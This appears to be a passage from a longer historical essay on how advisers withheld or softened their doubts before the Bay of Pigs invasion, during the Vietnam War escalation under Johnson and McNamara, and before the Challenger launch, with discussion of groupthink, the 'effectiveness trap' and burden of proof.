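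In March Kennedy decided that a landing at Trinidad would be too conspicuous, and within days the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs instead. The "fair chance" that people kept quoting therefore applied to a plan Kennedy had dropped. The Chiefs wrote that the Bay of Pigs was "feasible" but that Trinidad offered better prospects. Time compared the memoirs of two White House aides, Arthur Schlesinger and Theodore Sorensen. Schlesinger recalled that the Chiefs stated their preference "softly", whereas Sorensen wrote that they never told Kennedy or McNamara. The written record supports Schlesinger. Senior civilians seem to have noticed the word "feasible" but missed the comparison with Trinidad.

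The move also took away the plan's fallback. At Trinidad, defeated exiles could have retreated into the mountains and fought on as guerrillas, an option that had made the plan much more attractive to Kennedy. The Bay of Pigs was 80 miles from those mountains, with swamps in between. On 29 March Kennedy asked Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, whether the men could still become guerrillas if the landing failed. According to the State Department's summary, Bissell answered that they would have to be withdrawn. But on 8 April Kennedy told Schlesinger that the men could "melt into the mountains". Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, remembered Bissell telling him around the same time that the odds of success were about two in three and that failure was almost impossible, because the men could always turn guerrilla.

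The president may not have taken in Bissell's correct answer during the long meeting on 29 March, or someone may have reassured him later. General Maxwell Taylor's official inquiry concluded that belief in the guerrilla option had "greatly influenced" the decision.

Kennedy's remaining doubts seem to have faded on 13 April, when Colonel Jack Hawkins, an experienced Marine working with the brigade, sent a glowing report. He wrote that the brigade's officers had "supreme confidence" that they would win, and added, "I share their confidence." Robert Kennedy later said this report did more than any other paper to persuade his brother to go ahead. But some of the confidence that reached the president came from men his own government had misinformed. CIA trainers had told the exiles that they were a small part of a larger force, that hundreds of guerrillas would join them and that the United States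 would help if necessary.

Hawkins had also written before Kennedy ordered a smaller first air strike and cancelled the second. When he heard about the cancellation, he shouted that it was criminally negligent. Bissell and the CIA's deputy director, Charles Cabell, protested to Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, who offered to let them speak to Kennedy. They declined. Cabell later phoned Kennedy at about four in the morning to make his case, but the landing had already begun and Kennedy refused.

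### What the CIA knew about needing American forces

In his internal history of the operation, CIA staff historian Jack Pfeiffer quotes a paper that the agency's Cuba task force wrote on 15 November 1960 to prepare Bissell for his first briefing of Kennedy, then president-elect, three days later. The task force judged that the original plan, which relied on unrest inside Cuba, had become unachievable. It thought the same of the newer idea of landing 1,500 to 3,000 men to seize a beach with an airstrip, unless the CIA and the Defense Department carried it out together. People sometimes leave out that condition and describe the paper as a verdict that the invasion couldn't work.

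Pfeiffer's history offers no evidence that Bissell told Kennedy this. Pfeiffer also asks how a landing that needed the Defense Department in November could have become achievable by the following March with fewer men and without the department's forces.

Officials in other departments had similar doubts. *The "Confessions" of Allen Dulles* (Vandenbroucke, 1984) cites a memo of 18 January 1961, two days before Kennedy's inauguration, that summarised a joint evaluation by the CIA, the Defense Department and the State Department's Latin American bureau. Officials there had concluded that the plan "might not succeed" in overthrowing Castro, so they assumed that nobody would launch it unless the government was ready to do whatever else was needed, openly or covertly, to guarantee success. Kennedy ruled out American intervention and launched it anyway. The memo went to a senior State Department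 official who was about to leave with the old administration, and it's unclear whether Kennedy ever learned of the assumption.

He did hear something like it from the military. On 25 January the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told him that existing plans called for American forces to support the guerrillas after they entered Cuba, and a study by Gray's committee had found that removing Castro would require American backing. But the CIA's leaders were more optimistic. At a CIA briefing on 30 January, according to a chronology from the A-Mark Foundation, officials said the landing would need no overt American military support beyond one ship. They rated the chance of holding the initial area long enough as "very high". A new president could see this as a disagreement between two agencies that each preferred their own methods. He would probably have found the November paper harder to dismiss,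 because its doubts came from the people planning the invasion.

Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, left evidence that some of the withholding was deliberate. In 1965, angry at Schlesinger's and Sorensen's accounts, he drafted a long reply but never published it. Vandenbroucke found his handwritten notes among the drafts. Dulles wrote that Kennedy held views of the plan "not consistent with the realities of the situation". For example, Kennedy wanted a quiet landing that the government could deny, but he also expected it to set off a revolt, which required as many Cubans as possible to hear about it. Dulles and his colleagues didn't object, because an argument might only "harden the decision against the type of action we required". They expected Kennedy to authorise whatever the invasion needed once it was in trouble.

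This is a more serious failure than Gray's choice of a vague word. Gray thought he was warning people, whereas Dulles saw that the president misunderstood the plan and preferred not to correct him. Dulles wrote the notes years later, and they partly serve to shift the blame, since he goes on to say that American help would have given the exiles a good chance. But his admission that he left a president misinformed deserves some weight because it goes against his own interest.

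In his reply to Vandenbroucke, Bissell denied that the CIA had concealed its judgements. He said that nearly everyone in the White House and the CIA had fooled themselves into thinking the government could deny its role, although anyone who read the New York Times should have known better. He also said the planners had repeatedly explained the need for air cover. He accepted more blame for the guerrilla option, which the CIA had "rather lightheartedly" assumed would work in the swamps. His reply makes it less likely that there was a general plot to mislead Kennedy, but it doesn't refute what Dulles wrote about his own motives.

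### Schlesinger's memos and Fulbright's speech

Schlesinger, a Harvard historian who had just become a special assistant to the president, wrote to Kennedy in February opposing the invasion because it would damage the new administration's image. He then sat through planning meetings without objecting. He thought that a professor new to government would carry little weight against the CIA and the Joint Chiefs, and that persisting would only earn him a "name as a nuisance".

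Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, learned about the plan from newspapers. He also first raised his objections in private, handing Kennedy a memo on 30 March. He argued that the invasion was illegal and immoral, and that the exiles might meet resistance they couldn't overcome alone, in which case the United States would have to choose between letting them fail and sending more and more help. Kennedy read the memo but did not respond. Fulbright thought it would be rude to press him, so he let the matter drop until Kennedy invited him to a planning meeting on 4 April.

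Fulbright repeated his main objections there in front of the plan's supporters. Schlesinger admired the speech but thought it moved nobody except himself and perhaps the president. Kennedy went round the senior advisers asking each for something close to a yes or no, instead of opening a discussion. Nobody said no, though several later claimed to have had serious doubts. Kennedy didn't call on Schlesinger or the other junior officials.

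After the meeting, Kennedy took Schlesinger aside and asked what he thought. Schlesinger said he opposed the invasion but felt he had explained himself badly, so he came in at half past six the next morning to write a clearer memo. He wrote that Castro was probably too strong for a single landing to topple, and that the operation would turn into a long civil war, with growing pressure to send in the Marines.

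Schlesinger did share his doubts with the one person who could stop the invasion, so he wasn't silent in Knoll et al.'s sense. But because he shared them only in private, Dulles and Bissell never had to answer them. Dulles was privately counting on Kennedy to send help rather than accept defeat, which was close to what Schlesinger had predicted about the Marines. If someone had insisted on an answer in the meeting, Dulles would have had to reveal this expectation or deny it in front of the Chiefs.

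Private doubts also don't encourage other doubters to speak up. Chester Bowles, Rusk's deputy, sat in for him at one planning meeting and addressed his memorandum against the invasion to Rusk, not to Kennedy. Rusk replied that the plan wasn't going to amount to anything and kept giving only gentle warnings in meetings. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, told Schlesinger on 8 April that he wouldn't go ahead if the choice were his, but that "this is Kennedy's show". Each of these men could have made it easier for the next to object. The people at the 4 April meeting heard one outsider oppose the plan and every adviser who was asked support it.

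Schlesinger later admitted that his memos had been the easy way out, because they looked good on the record and were unlikely to change the decision. On 10 April he was already advising President Kennedy on how to limit the political damage, including by having subordinates tell any lies. The next day Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and not to "push it any further".

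Fulbright's example doesn't prove that speaking openly would have worked. He risked less than Schlesinger would have, because Kennedy couldn't fire a senator, and he still failed to persuade Kennedy. He asked the right question, what the United States would do if the exiles were losing, but open objections have limited effect if the leader doesn't make the plan's supporters respond to them.

### Group pressure or politics?

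In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis made these meetings his leading example of *groupthink*, in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop judging their options realistically. Signs of it include an illusion that everyone agrees, overconfidence, and members who censor their own doubts. A group may also have a "mindguard", someone who protects the leader from unwelcome opinions. Janis's example was Robert Kennedy's warning to Schlesinger. He contrasted the meetings with those of the 1962 missile crisis, by which time President Kennedy had changed his procedure.

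Janis relied heavily on Schlesinger's memoir. Bates and Rosenbloom call it invaluable on the atmosphere in the White House but advise reading it as history with some skepticism. In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), Roderick Kramer reexamined the case using declassified records and later recollections. He argued that Janis had overstated the group's influence and that Kennedy was mostly making a political calculation, weighing the political harm of canceling the invasion against the risks of going ahead.

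The documents contain a lot of evidence for Kramer's view. Kennedy had attacked Castro in his campaign, and he feared accusations that he had thrown away the last good chance to remove Castro. Dulles asked whether Kennedy was going to be "any less anti-Communist than Eisenhower". Disbanding the brigade would have sent hundreds of angry exiles home to tell everyone about the plan. Kennedy told Schlesinger that if the government had to get rid of them, it was "much better to dump them in Cuba". He also moved the landing site and cancelled the air strike largely for political reasons, although his military advisers preferred the Trinidad site and the CIA protested against the cancellation.

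Groupthink explains the meeting of 4 April better than it explains the rest of the episode. It also poorly describes a group whose members hardly knew one another. Kennedy had kept Dulles on from the previous administration and later said he couldn't judge what Dulles meant because he had never worked with him.

Official records may make Kramer's account look stronger than it is, because officials write down political arguments but rarely write that they kept quiet to fit in. A fairer test is whether advisers were franker in private, as they should have been if they were silent mainly because of pressure in the room. Schlesinger was franker in private, but the Chiefs toned down Gray's evaluation on paper before these meetings had begun, and Dulles kept quiet because he wanted the invasion to go ahead. A private conversation with Kennedy wouldn't have removed either reason. The documents therefore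 better support Kramer's account of why Kennedy approved the plan, while group pressure mainly helps to explain why so few people objected on 4 April.

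## Vietnam, 1965 to 1967: doubts kept back to stay influential

Advisers had about three months to voice doubts about the Bay of Pigs landing, but years to voice doubts about the Vietnam War. Some who doubted the war kept quiet because they hoped to have more influence later. In March 1965 President Lyndon Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign against communist North Vietnam. That summer he committed large numbers of American troops to defend South Vietnam against the North and its guerrilla allies, the Viet Cong. Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense, had recommended much of this, and critics called the war "McNamara's war".

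### What McNamara told his friends, Johnson and the public

In January 1966 McNamara had dinner with Arthur Schlesinger, by then out of government, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. He told them he thought a military solution was impossible and that a sensible aim would be "withdrawal with honor". Schlesinger recorded this in his diary. Seven months later, as The New York Times' *Ah, the heartache of the presidential adviser* points out, McNamara was still publicly urging a wider war.

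But McNamara had already given Johnson bad news. In the summer of 1965, in a paper reprinted as *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, he told Johnson that the Viet Cong were winning and that the chances of a favourable settlement were "small" under present conditions. He listed withdrawal as one of three options but recommended sending more troops. On 30 November, according to *This Day In History*, he again gave Johnson options, including seeking a compromise settlement. In his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* of October 1966, he recalled warning almost a year earlier that, even with the extra troops, there was about an even chance of a stand-off by early 1967.

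Within about two months, McNamara told the president that the odds of a stalemate were even and told his friends that a military solution was impossible. He may have grown more pessimistic in between, or he may have talked more freely over drinks. In either case, the estimate he gave the president still left room to hope for a win.

The gap had widened by the spring. *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968* quotes the diary of John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest aides, which records McNamara saying in April that he wanted to order the troops "to get out of there so bad that I can hardly stand it". At a formal meeting in June, he went along with bombing North Vietnam's fuel stores and observed that no senior military leader recommended anything else, but he didn't give his own view. Alone with Johnson, he said that the war scared him and that the enemy might be able to keep fighting "almost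 indefinitely". Like Schlesinger in 1961, he shared his doubts with the president privately, so the plan's supporters didn't have to answer them. His friends noticed that he pressed his views on Johnson less forcefully than he did on them.

In October 1966 McNamara came back from Vietnam and praised the military operations in public. He reported to Johnson that pacification, the effort to secure the countryside for the South Vietnamese government, had "gone backward", and advised him to stop expanding the war and press for negotiations. He wrote that he was "a little less pessimistic" in one respect, because the troops had done better than he expected. Colonel Robert Ginsburgh of the White House staff still found the memo "exceedingly and excessively pessimistic", according to the Office of the Historian's *September 19–November 27*. On 5 November, after meeting Johnson at his Texas ranch,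 McNamara reminded reporters that the enemy had been approaching possible victory about 15 months earlier, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* recounts.

Peter Osnos, an editor of McNamara's memoir, dates McNamara's first written break with Johnson to 19 May 1967, the date of the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. In the memo, which Johnson saw, McNamara opposed sending another 200,000 troops and wrote that there appeared to be "no attractive course of action". He thought the "big war" against North Vietnamese units was going well but the struggle against the Viet Cong was not, a more mixed assessment than *McNamara in Crisis* suggests when it describes the memo as an argument that the war was unwinnable. The bigger change was in his advice, since he now wanted the government to lower its aims and accept a role for the Viet Cong in the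 South. Some of his doubts were public by August, when he told a Senate committee that the United States couldn't "win the war on the cheap by bombing".

McNamara set out his full alternative at lunch with Johnson on 31 October 1967 and in a memorandum the next day. He proposed to stop adding troops, halt the bombing and gradually hand the fighting over to the South Vietnamese. He wrote that the likely course of the war would bring between 10,900 and 15,000 more deaths in the next 15 months. In a cover note, he told Johnson that their views might be incompatible, so he hadn't shown the paper to the Secretary of State, the national security adviser or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

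It's therefore hard to give a single date when McNamara told the president about his doubts. Johnson knew from 1965 that McNamara thought a stalemate quite likely, and from October 1966 that he wanted to stop expanding the war. Johnson didn't receive a full plan for getting out of the fighting until 22 months after the dinner with Schlesinger and Galbraith.

On the day of the memorandum, Johnson asked McNamara to brief the "Wise Men", a group of senior current and former officials, without revealing that memorandum or his own views. According to *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, by the national security adviser Walt Rostow, McNamara read from a CIA document to show that the bombing hadn't stopped men and arms from reaching the South, and everyone agreed. The blog Rolling Thunder Remembered is therefore not quite right to describe him as silent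 at the meeting. The Wise Men heard some of his evidence but not what he thought Johnson should do about it. Rostow was delighted with the other briefings, in which there was "hardly a word spoken that could not be given directly to the press", and he detected no sentiment for pulling out.

McNamara later said he never heard from Johnson about the memorandum. On 29 November Johnson announced that McNamara was leaving to run the World Bank. *McNamara in Crisis* concludes that Johnson fired him, although McNamara claimed not to know whether he had quit or been fired.

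### How many troops, and for how long?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, by contrast, thought Johnson was doing too little to win. In *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), H. R. McMaster, an army officer and historian, accuses them of failing to press Johnson with their estimates of how many troops and years victory would require.

At least one of the chiefs did give Johnson figures. General Wallace Greene, the head of the Marine Corps, told him on 22 July 1965 that it would take five years and 500,000 troops, according to the notes of a White House meeting. Two days earlier, McNamara had sent Johnson a plan that implied about 275,000 by the end of 1966, according to Vassar's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara’s Memo to President Johnson*. McMaster's charge therefore makes more sense as a complaint that the chiefs didn't persist. Greene gave his estimate, but they didn't insist that Johnson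 accept or reject it before he sent the first group of troops. Some officers later complained to Time that civilians had ignored suggestions for up to 750,000 troops, but by then gradual escalation had gone badly, which gave them a reason to remember having asked for more.

McMaster also calls the chiefs "five silent men". This is hard to reconcile with *Chairmen in Crisis* (Poole and Andrade, 2013), the official history, which covers the planning of the air war in 1964. In January of that year the chiefs urged bolder action, including bombing the North and possibly sending American troops. In March they wrote to McNamara that they did not believe his programme would be enough to turn the tide without action against the North. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, then gave Johnson a weaker version of this judgement, saying that they found the programme "acceptable" but that it "may not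 be sufficient".

The chiefs also had few chances to correct that impression. Johnson discussed the war at informal Tuesday lunches with his top civilian advisers and didn't regularly invite any of the chiefs until late 1967. When the chiefs disagreed among themselves about how soon to attack the North, McNamara took no further action. General Earle Wheeler, who succeeded Taylor as chairman, persuaded them to present a united front, but this didn't help much. After one White House meeting, he reported that the only disagreement with their paper was over the course of action it recommended.

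The official account differs from McMaster's on where the advice failed. Poole and Andrade, who worked for the chiefs' own history office, write that the chiefs gave blunt written advice and civilians rejected it. We can't tell from the 1964 debate whether the chiefs should have pressed harder over troop numbers in 1965.

By May 1967 Johnson certainly had estimates of how long the war might last. McNamara reported in a memorandum that month that General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, thought it could last another five years with the approved force of about 470,000. Westmoreland thought 100,000 more men could cut this to three years and 200,000 more to two. Greene's figures in 1965 had implied that the war would end in 1970. Westmoreland's estimate for the approved force, which was nearly as large as Greene had wanted, implied that it could last until 1972.

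### Johnson's meeting with the chiefs in November 1965

The chiefs did once take their case directly to Johnson, at least according to the junior officer who carried their map. His account appears in History News Network's *The Day It Became the Longest War*. In November 1965 they asked for a private meeting to recommend mining the port of Haiphong, blockading the coast and bombing Hanoi with B-52s. The Oval Office had no easel, so the officer had to hold up the map.

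Johnson listened politely while Wheeler and two others spoke. He asked the heads of the Army and the Marines, who were providing the ground troops, whether they fully agreed, and they said yes. He turned his back for a minute, then began screaming obscenities at them. He accused them of trying to shift the blame for World War III onto him and told them he didn't care about their military advice. Then he calmed down and demanded to know what Wheeler would do if he were president. Wheeler replied that no one could put himself in Johnson's place and that the decision was "yours and yours alone". Johnson asked the others the same question, and they supported Wheeler. He then threw them all out.

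The officer told this story long afterwards and believed that the chiefs' plan would have won the war, so his details need some caution. Johnson also had reason to be afraid, because China had sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers into Korea 15 years earlier and the CIA couldn't predict what it would do this time. But if the meeting went roughly as the officer describes, the chiefs learned that even a unanimous recommendation through the proper channel could get them humiliated. Wheeler's answer would have been safe to give in future, though it would have told Johnson nothing.

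Wheeler did become more accommodating. Poole and Andrade write that by 1968 he was repeatedly scaling back the chiefs' recommendations, hoping to keep the administration in the war. He could have had this motive even if no one had ever shouted at him.

### Ball's licence to object and Humphrey's exile

George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against the war openly and often. On 1 July 1965 he sent Johnson a memo advising him to cut American losses and seek a compromise. Johnson didn't punish him. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House until 1966, watched the other officials turn Ball into their resident devil's advocate. According to *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), they asked Ball to speak whenever they were about to escalate. This let him feel that he had fought for what was right and let them feel that they had listened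 before they went ahead. Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits that he enjoyed being called his own boss's "favorite dove".

This treatment made Ball's objections less informative, just as silence is uninformative from someone who never objects. Once his colleagues expected him to object every time, they could treat his objections as part of the procedure and ignore their content.

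Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's vice president, fared worse after he made a political case for withdrawal in a memo of 17 February 1965. He argued that because Johnson had just won a landslide election, he would never have a safer year to withdraw, and that the political damage from the war would only grow. Johnson responded by shutting him out of discussions on Vietnam for about a year. Humphrey regained his place by defending the war in public.

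Anyone watching could see that an adviser who dissented might keep his job but lose his influence, as Ball did, or lose both. Neither example would have encouraged anyone else to voice doubts.

### The effectiveness trap

Thomson thought doubters kept quiet mainly to protect their "effectiveness", the mixture of skill, style and connections that makes people in government listen to an official. He called this the *effectiveness trap*. An official who objects too often gets a reputation for losing his effectiveness, so doubters give way on one issue to keep their influence over the next. The same reasoning keeps them from resigning, because outside the government they can't prevent even a few bad decisions. Unlike someone affected by groupthink, an adviser in this trap may judge the options well.

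Suppose an adviser can object strongly only once before he loses his access. He thinks an objection today has a 10 per cent chance of changing the policy, and that next year, when the policy has visibly failed, the chance will be 20 per cent, so he waits. But by next year thousands more soldiers have died, the president has staked more on winning, and the real chance is 5 per cent. The adviser still expects it to improve, so he waits again. His reasoning is sound each time except for the forecast that a better occasion is coming, because in a war that keeps growing, the best occasion to object has often already passed.

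McNamara fits much of this pattern. In May 1966 he gave a speech in Montreal questioning the idea that security depends only on military power. A few months later he told a closed meeting at Harvard that the speech had been a luxury, that his job was "keeping the lid on Vietnam", and that in that battle "Montreal cost me plenty". He stayed in office partly because he believed he could hold back more drastic military action, and he probably did hold some of it back for a while. But the influence he was saving for later was shrinking. Johnson increasingly overruled him, approving bombing targets that he had rejected, and McNaughton wrote in his diary that his boss was losing power.

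The wish to stay influential explains McNamara's secrecy in November 1967 less well. He had little influence left to protect by then, yet he still hid his memorandum from his colleagues and kept his recommendations from the Wise Men. *McNamara in Crisis* attributes this to his loyalty to Johnson. A loyal adviser may stay silent even when he gains nothing by it, so promising him continued access wouldn't make him speak.

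Ball fits Thomson's argument less well, because he spoke up early and kept his access until he left in the autumn of 1966. The fear of losing access therefore can't have been equally justified for everyone. But Thomson also argues that the wish to stay influential keeps advisers from resigning in protest, and Ball didn't resign in protest. In November 1967 he was one of the Wise Men and, according to Rostow, suggested using the bombing as a bargaining chip. Thomson allows that things might have got worse faster without Ball, which can't be ruled out.

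### Would more candour have changed Johnson's mind?

Perhaps Johnson didn't need more candour, because he already knew the prospects were poor. Reinstein (2018) argues in *The Way a Drunk Uses a Lamp Post* that Kennedy and Johnson both received pessimistic intelligence and disregarded it, because they and most of their advisers considered defeat unacceptable. In 1967, another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* reported the CIA's view that none of the bombing options would weaken North Vietnam's determination. On 4 October Johnson told his advisers that the bombing must be hurting the enemy, saying "Despite any reports to the contrary, I can feel it in my bones", and nobody in the room objected. Reinstein also puts some of the blame on the analysts, who used vague language and often cited no sources, which made their reports easier to ignore.

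Francis Bator, Johnson's deputy national security adviser, offers a reason Johnson might have wanted to ignore doubts about the war. He argues in *No Good Choices* that the key to Johnson's conduct in Vietnam was his passion for his domestic programme, the Great Society. Withdrawal would have exposed Johnson to the charge of losing a country to communism, and openly asking for the full cost of the war would have given Congress an excuse to cut his social spending. Johnson's handling of the budget supports this. He had McNamara delay asking Congress for the full cost of the 1965 escalation, hoping that a low budget would get the Great Society authorised. If Bator is right, Johnson escalated by stages because he understood the costs and wanted to hide them, and a franker McNamara would have told him little he didn't know.

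Bator liked and admired Johnson and had no direct role in Vietnam policy, but his argument explains why so many warnings had so little effect. The argument is less convincing as proof that McNamara's candour wouldn't have mattered. In July 1965 Johnson could tell himself that Ball was nearly alone among his senior advisers. He couldn't have told himself that if the Secretary of Defense had agreed with Ball in front of the others.

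Other people might also have used what McNamara knew. Johnson seems to have thought so, since he told McNamara to keep his views from the Wise Men and then sent him to the World Bank, whose rules kept him out of domestic politics. In March 1968, after the Tet Offensive showed how strong the communists still were, Johnson called much the same group together again. The briefings were bleak, and most members advised him to start getting out. Within days he cut back the bombing and announced that he wouldn't run for re-election. Tet might have changed the Wise Men's minds without any briefing, so it's impossible to know what they would have made of McNamara's memorandum five months earlier.

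## The Challenger launch, 1986: engineers' objections that stopped below the top

The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger argued their case for hours to the managers responsible and put their advice on charts, but the officials who gave the final approval never heard about their objections. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts.

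The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's booster rockets for the American space agency, NASA. Most of what we know about their argument comes from testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman. According to the Online Ethics Center, Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, alerted the commission to the teleconference held the night before the launch. The witnesses had strong reason to defend themselves, since they testified after seven people had died, but they agreed about most of what was said.

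### Why cold mattered

Each booster was a stack of four segments. At each joint between segments, two rubber O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping, with the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission explains that the pressure at ignition widened the gap between the metal parts, so the rings had to seal it within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is slow to return to its shape. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the metal moved away. At 75°F the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

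The coldest launch so far had been in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal engineer, inspected the boosters afterwards and found that gas had got past the first ring in two joints, leaving black soot. The forecast for the morning of 28 January 1986 was about 26°F.

### The teleconference of 27 January

Thiokol first raised the problem in a call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only "some questions and issues". Lovingood suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, but Reinartz decided against it.

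The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained why he feared the cold. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but he knew the conditions were "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, supported him.

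George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, disputed Thiokol's reading of the data. By his own account, he may also have complained that a 53-degree rule could delay the launch until April.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the Thiokol group in Utah talked for about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad for the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading them. Mason then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth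 manager decided to recommend launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of it.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster then signed the recommendation and faxed it to NASA.

Boisjoly stayed silent because he had already made his case and believed that managers had the right to decide. McDonald was silent too, but he was in Florida with Reinartz and Mulloy and had spent the break arguing with them against launching, so Reinartz knew that at least one person on the line disagreed. Hardy, in Alabama, didn't know of anyone who did. The only remark he had heard from McDonald was about the backup ring, and he had taken it as support for the launch. McDonald had to choose that night between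 contradicting his own company in front of its customer and saying nothing. NASA's later dissent procedures give people in his position a formal way to object.

### What the people at the top heard

Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the ships that were supposed to recover the boosters from a rough sea, but they didn't mention the O-rings. At about five in the morning they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that the matter was resolved. Lucas saw Kilminster's fax and knew that Thiokol had first advised waiting for 53°F. He had no part in approving launches, and he didn't pass this information on to anyone who did.

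The commission's chairman later asked Aldrich, Jesse Moore (NASA's head of space flight), the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center whether they had known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. All four said they had not.

Mulloy defended his silence by saying that the launch rules set no limit on joint temperature, so he needed no waiver, and that his office settled many problems without telling Aldrich, which may have been normal practice. But the statement "Thiokol recommends launching" left out that Thiokol had recommended against launching an hour earlier and that its seal specialists still disagreed. Aldrich needed to know both facts to judge how much weight to give the recommendation.

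If Thiokol's managers had stuck to their first recommendation, Challenger probably wouldn't have launched that morning. Hardy had promised before the launch not to overrule the contractor, and other people on the call remembered it. The launch director later testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known of the engineers' objections, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that the others would have. Those statements are weaker evidence because they are easy to make after a disaster.

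### Proving that the seals would fail

Lund said he had changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its rockets were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. He noticed the change only several days later. Mason said NASA's reaction had made little difference to him, but the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had given way to please a major customer.

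Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of the boosters' six joints of this kind held, so anyone who had "proved" that all six would fail would have been wrong.

If the engineers had known that there was a 20 per cent chance of losing the shuttle, they still couldn't have proved that it would explode, because it probably wouldn't. NASA couldn't have proved that it was safe either. When neither side can prove its case, whoever has the burden of proof loses, so the shuttle flies if the doubters have it. A leader who asks his advisers whether they can prove that a plan will fail will nearly always hear "no", even from an adviser who gives it only a 30 per cent chance of success.

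Something similar happened with the concern about ice on the launch pad. Rockwell International had built the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carried the crew. On the morning of the launch, the head of its shuttle division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. One of them remembered telling Aldrich's meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered him declining to give an unqualified "go" but not asking for a delay. "Cannot assure" is a refusal if a contractor has to prove that a launch is safe, but Aldrich took it to mean a small extra risk. The commission blamed Rockwell for being ambiguous and also criticised NASA for seeming to require contractors to prove that a launch was unsafe. It found that the ice hadn't caused the accident.

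### What the charts left out

Thiokol's engineers also had better evidence than they showed. The people on the call compared the temperatures of the flights on which O-rings had been damaged, and these ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. They left out the flights without damage. When the Presidential Commission included every flight, the pattern was clear:

| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage or leaking gas |
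|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence that temperature mattered, because the commission chose its temperature cutoff after seeing the results. Still, it would have been a good answer to the person who mentioned the 75-degree launch.

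Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* attributes the engineers' failure to persuade NASA to a lack of data. They did lack data on launches anywhere near 26°F, but nobody had properly analysed the data they had from 24 flights. Boisjoly's private assessment was therefore better founded than it sounded. A manager who heard him say he couldn't quantify his concern could honestly have thought it was a hunch.

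The recommended limit of 53°F also looked arbitrary, since it came from the flight with the worst soot. McDonald said he could see why NASA challenged the limit, but not why NASA would accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

After the accident, Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a shuttle flight was to end in disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the working engineers' estimates were around 1 in 100, while management's were as low as 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

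NASA's record of 24 safe shuttle flights didn't rule out a risk of 1 in 100, since at that risk there was still a 79 per cent chance that all 24 would return safely. Other rockets gave better evidence. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

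The estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle came from different people, about 1 in 100 from engineers and 1 in 100,000 from managers, so the gap doesn't show that anyone privately believed one figure and told the public the other. Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated to protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. NASA argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

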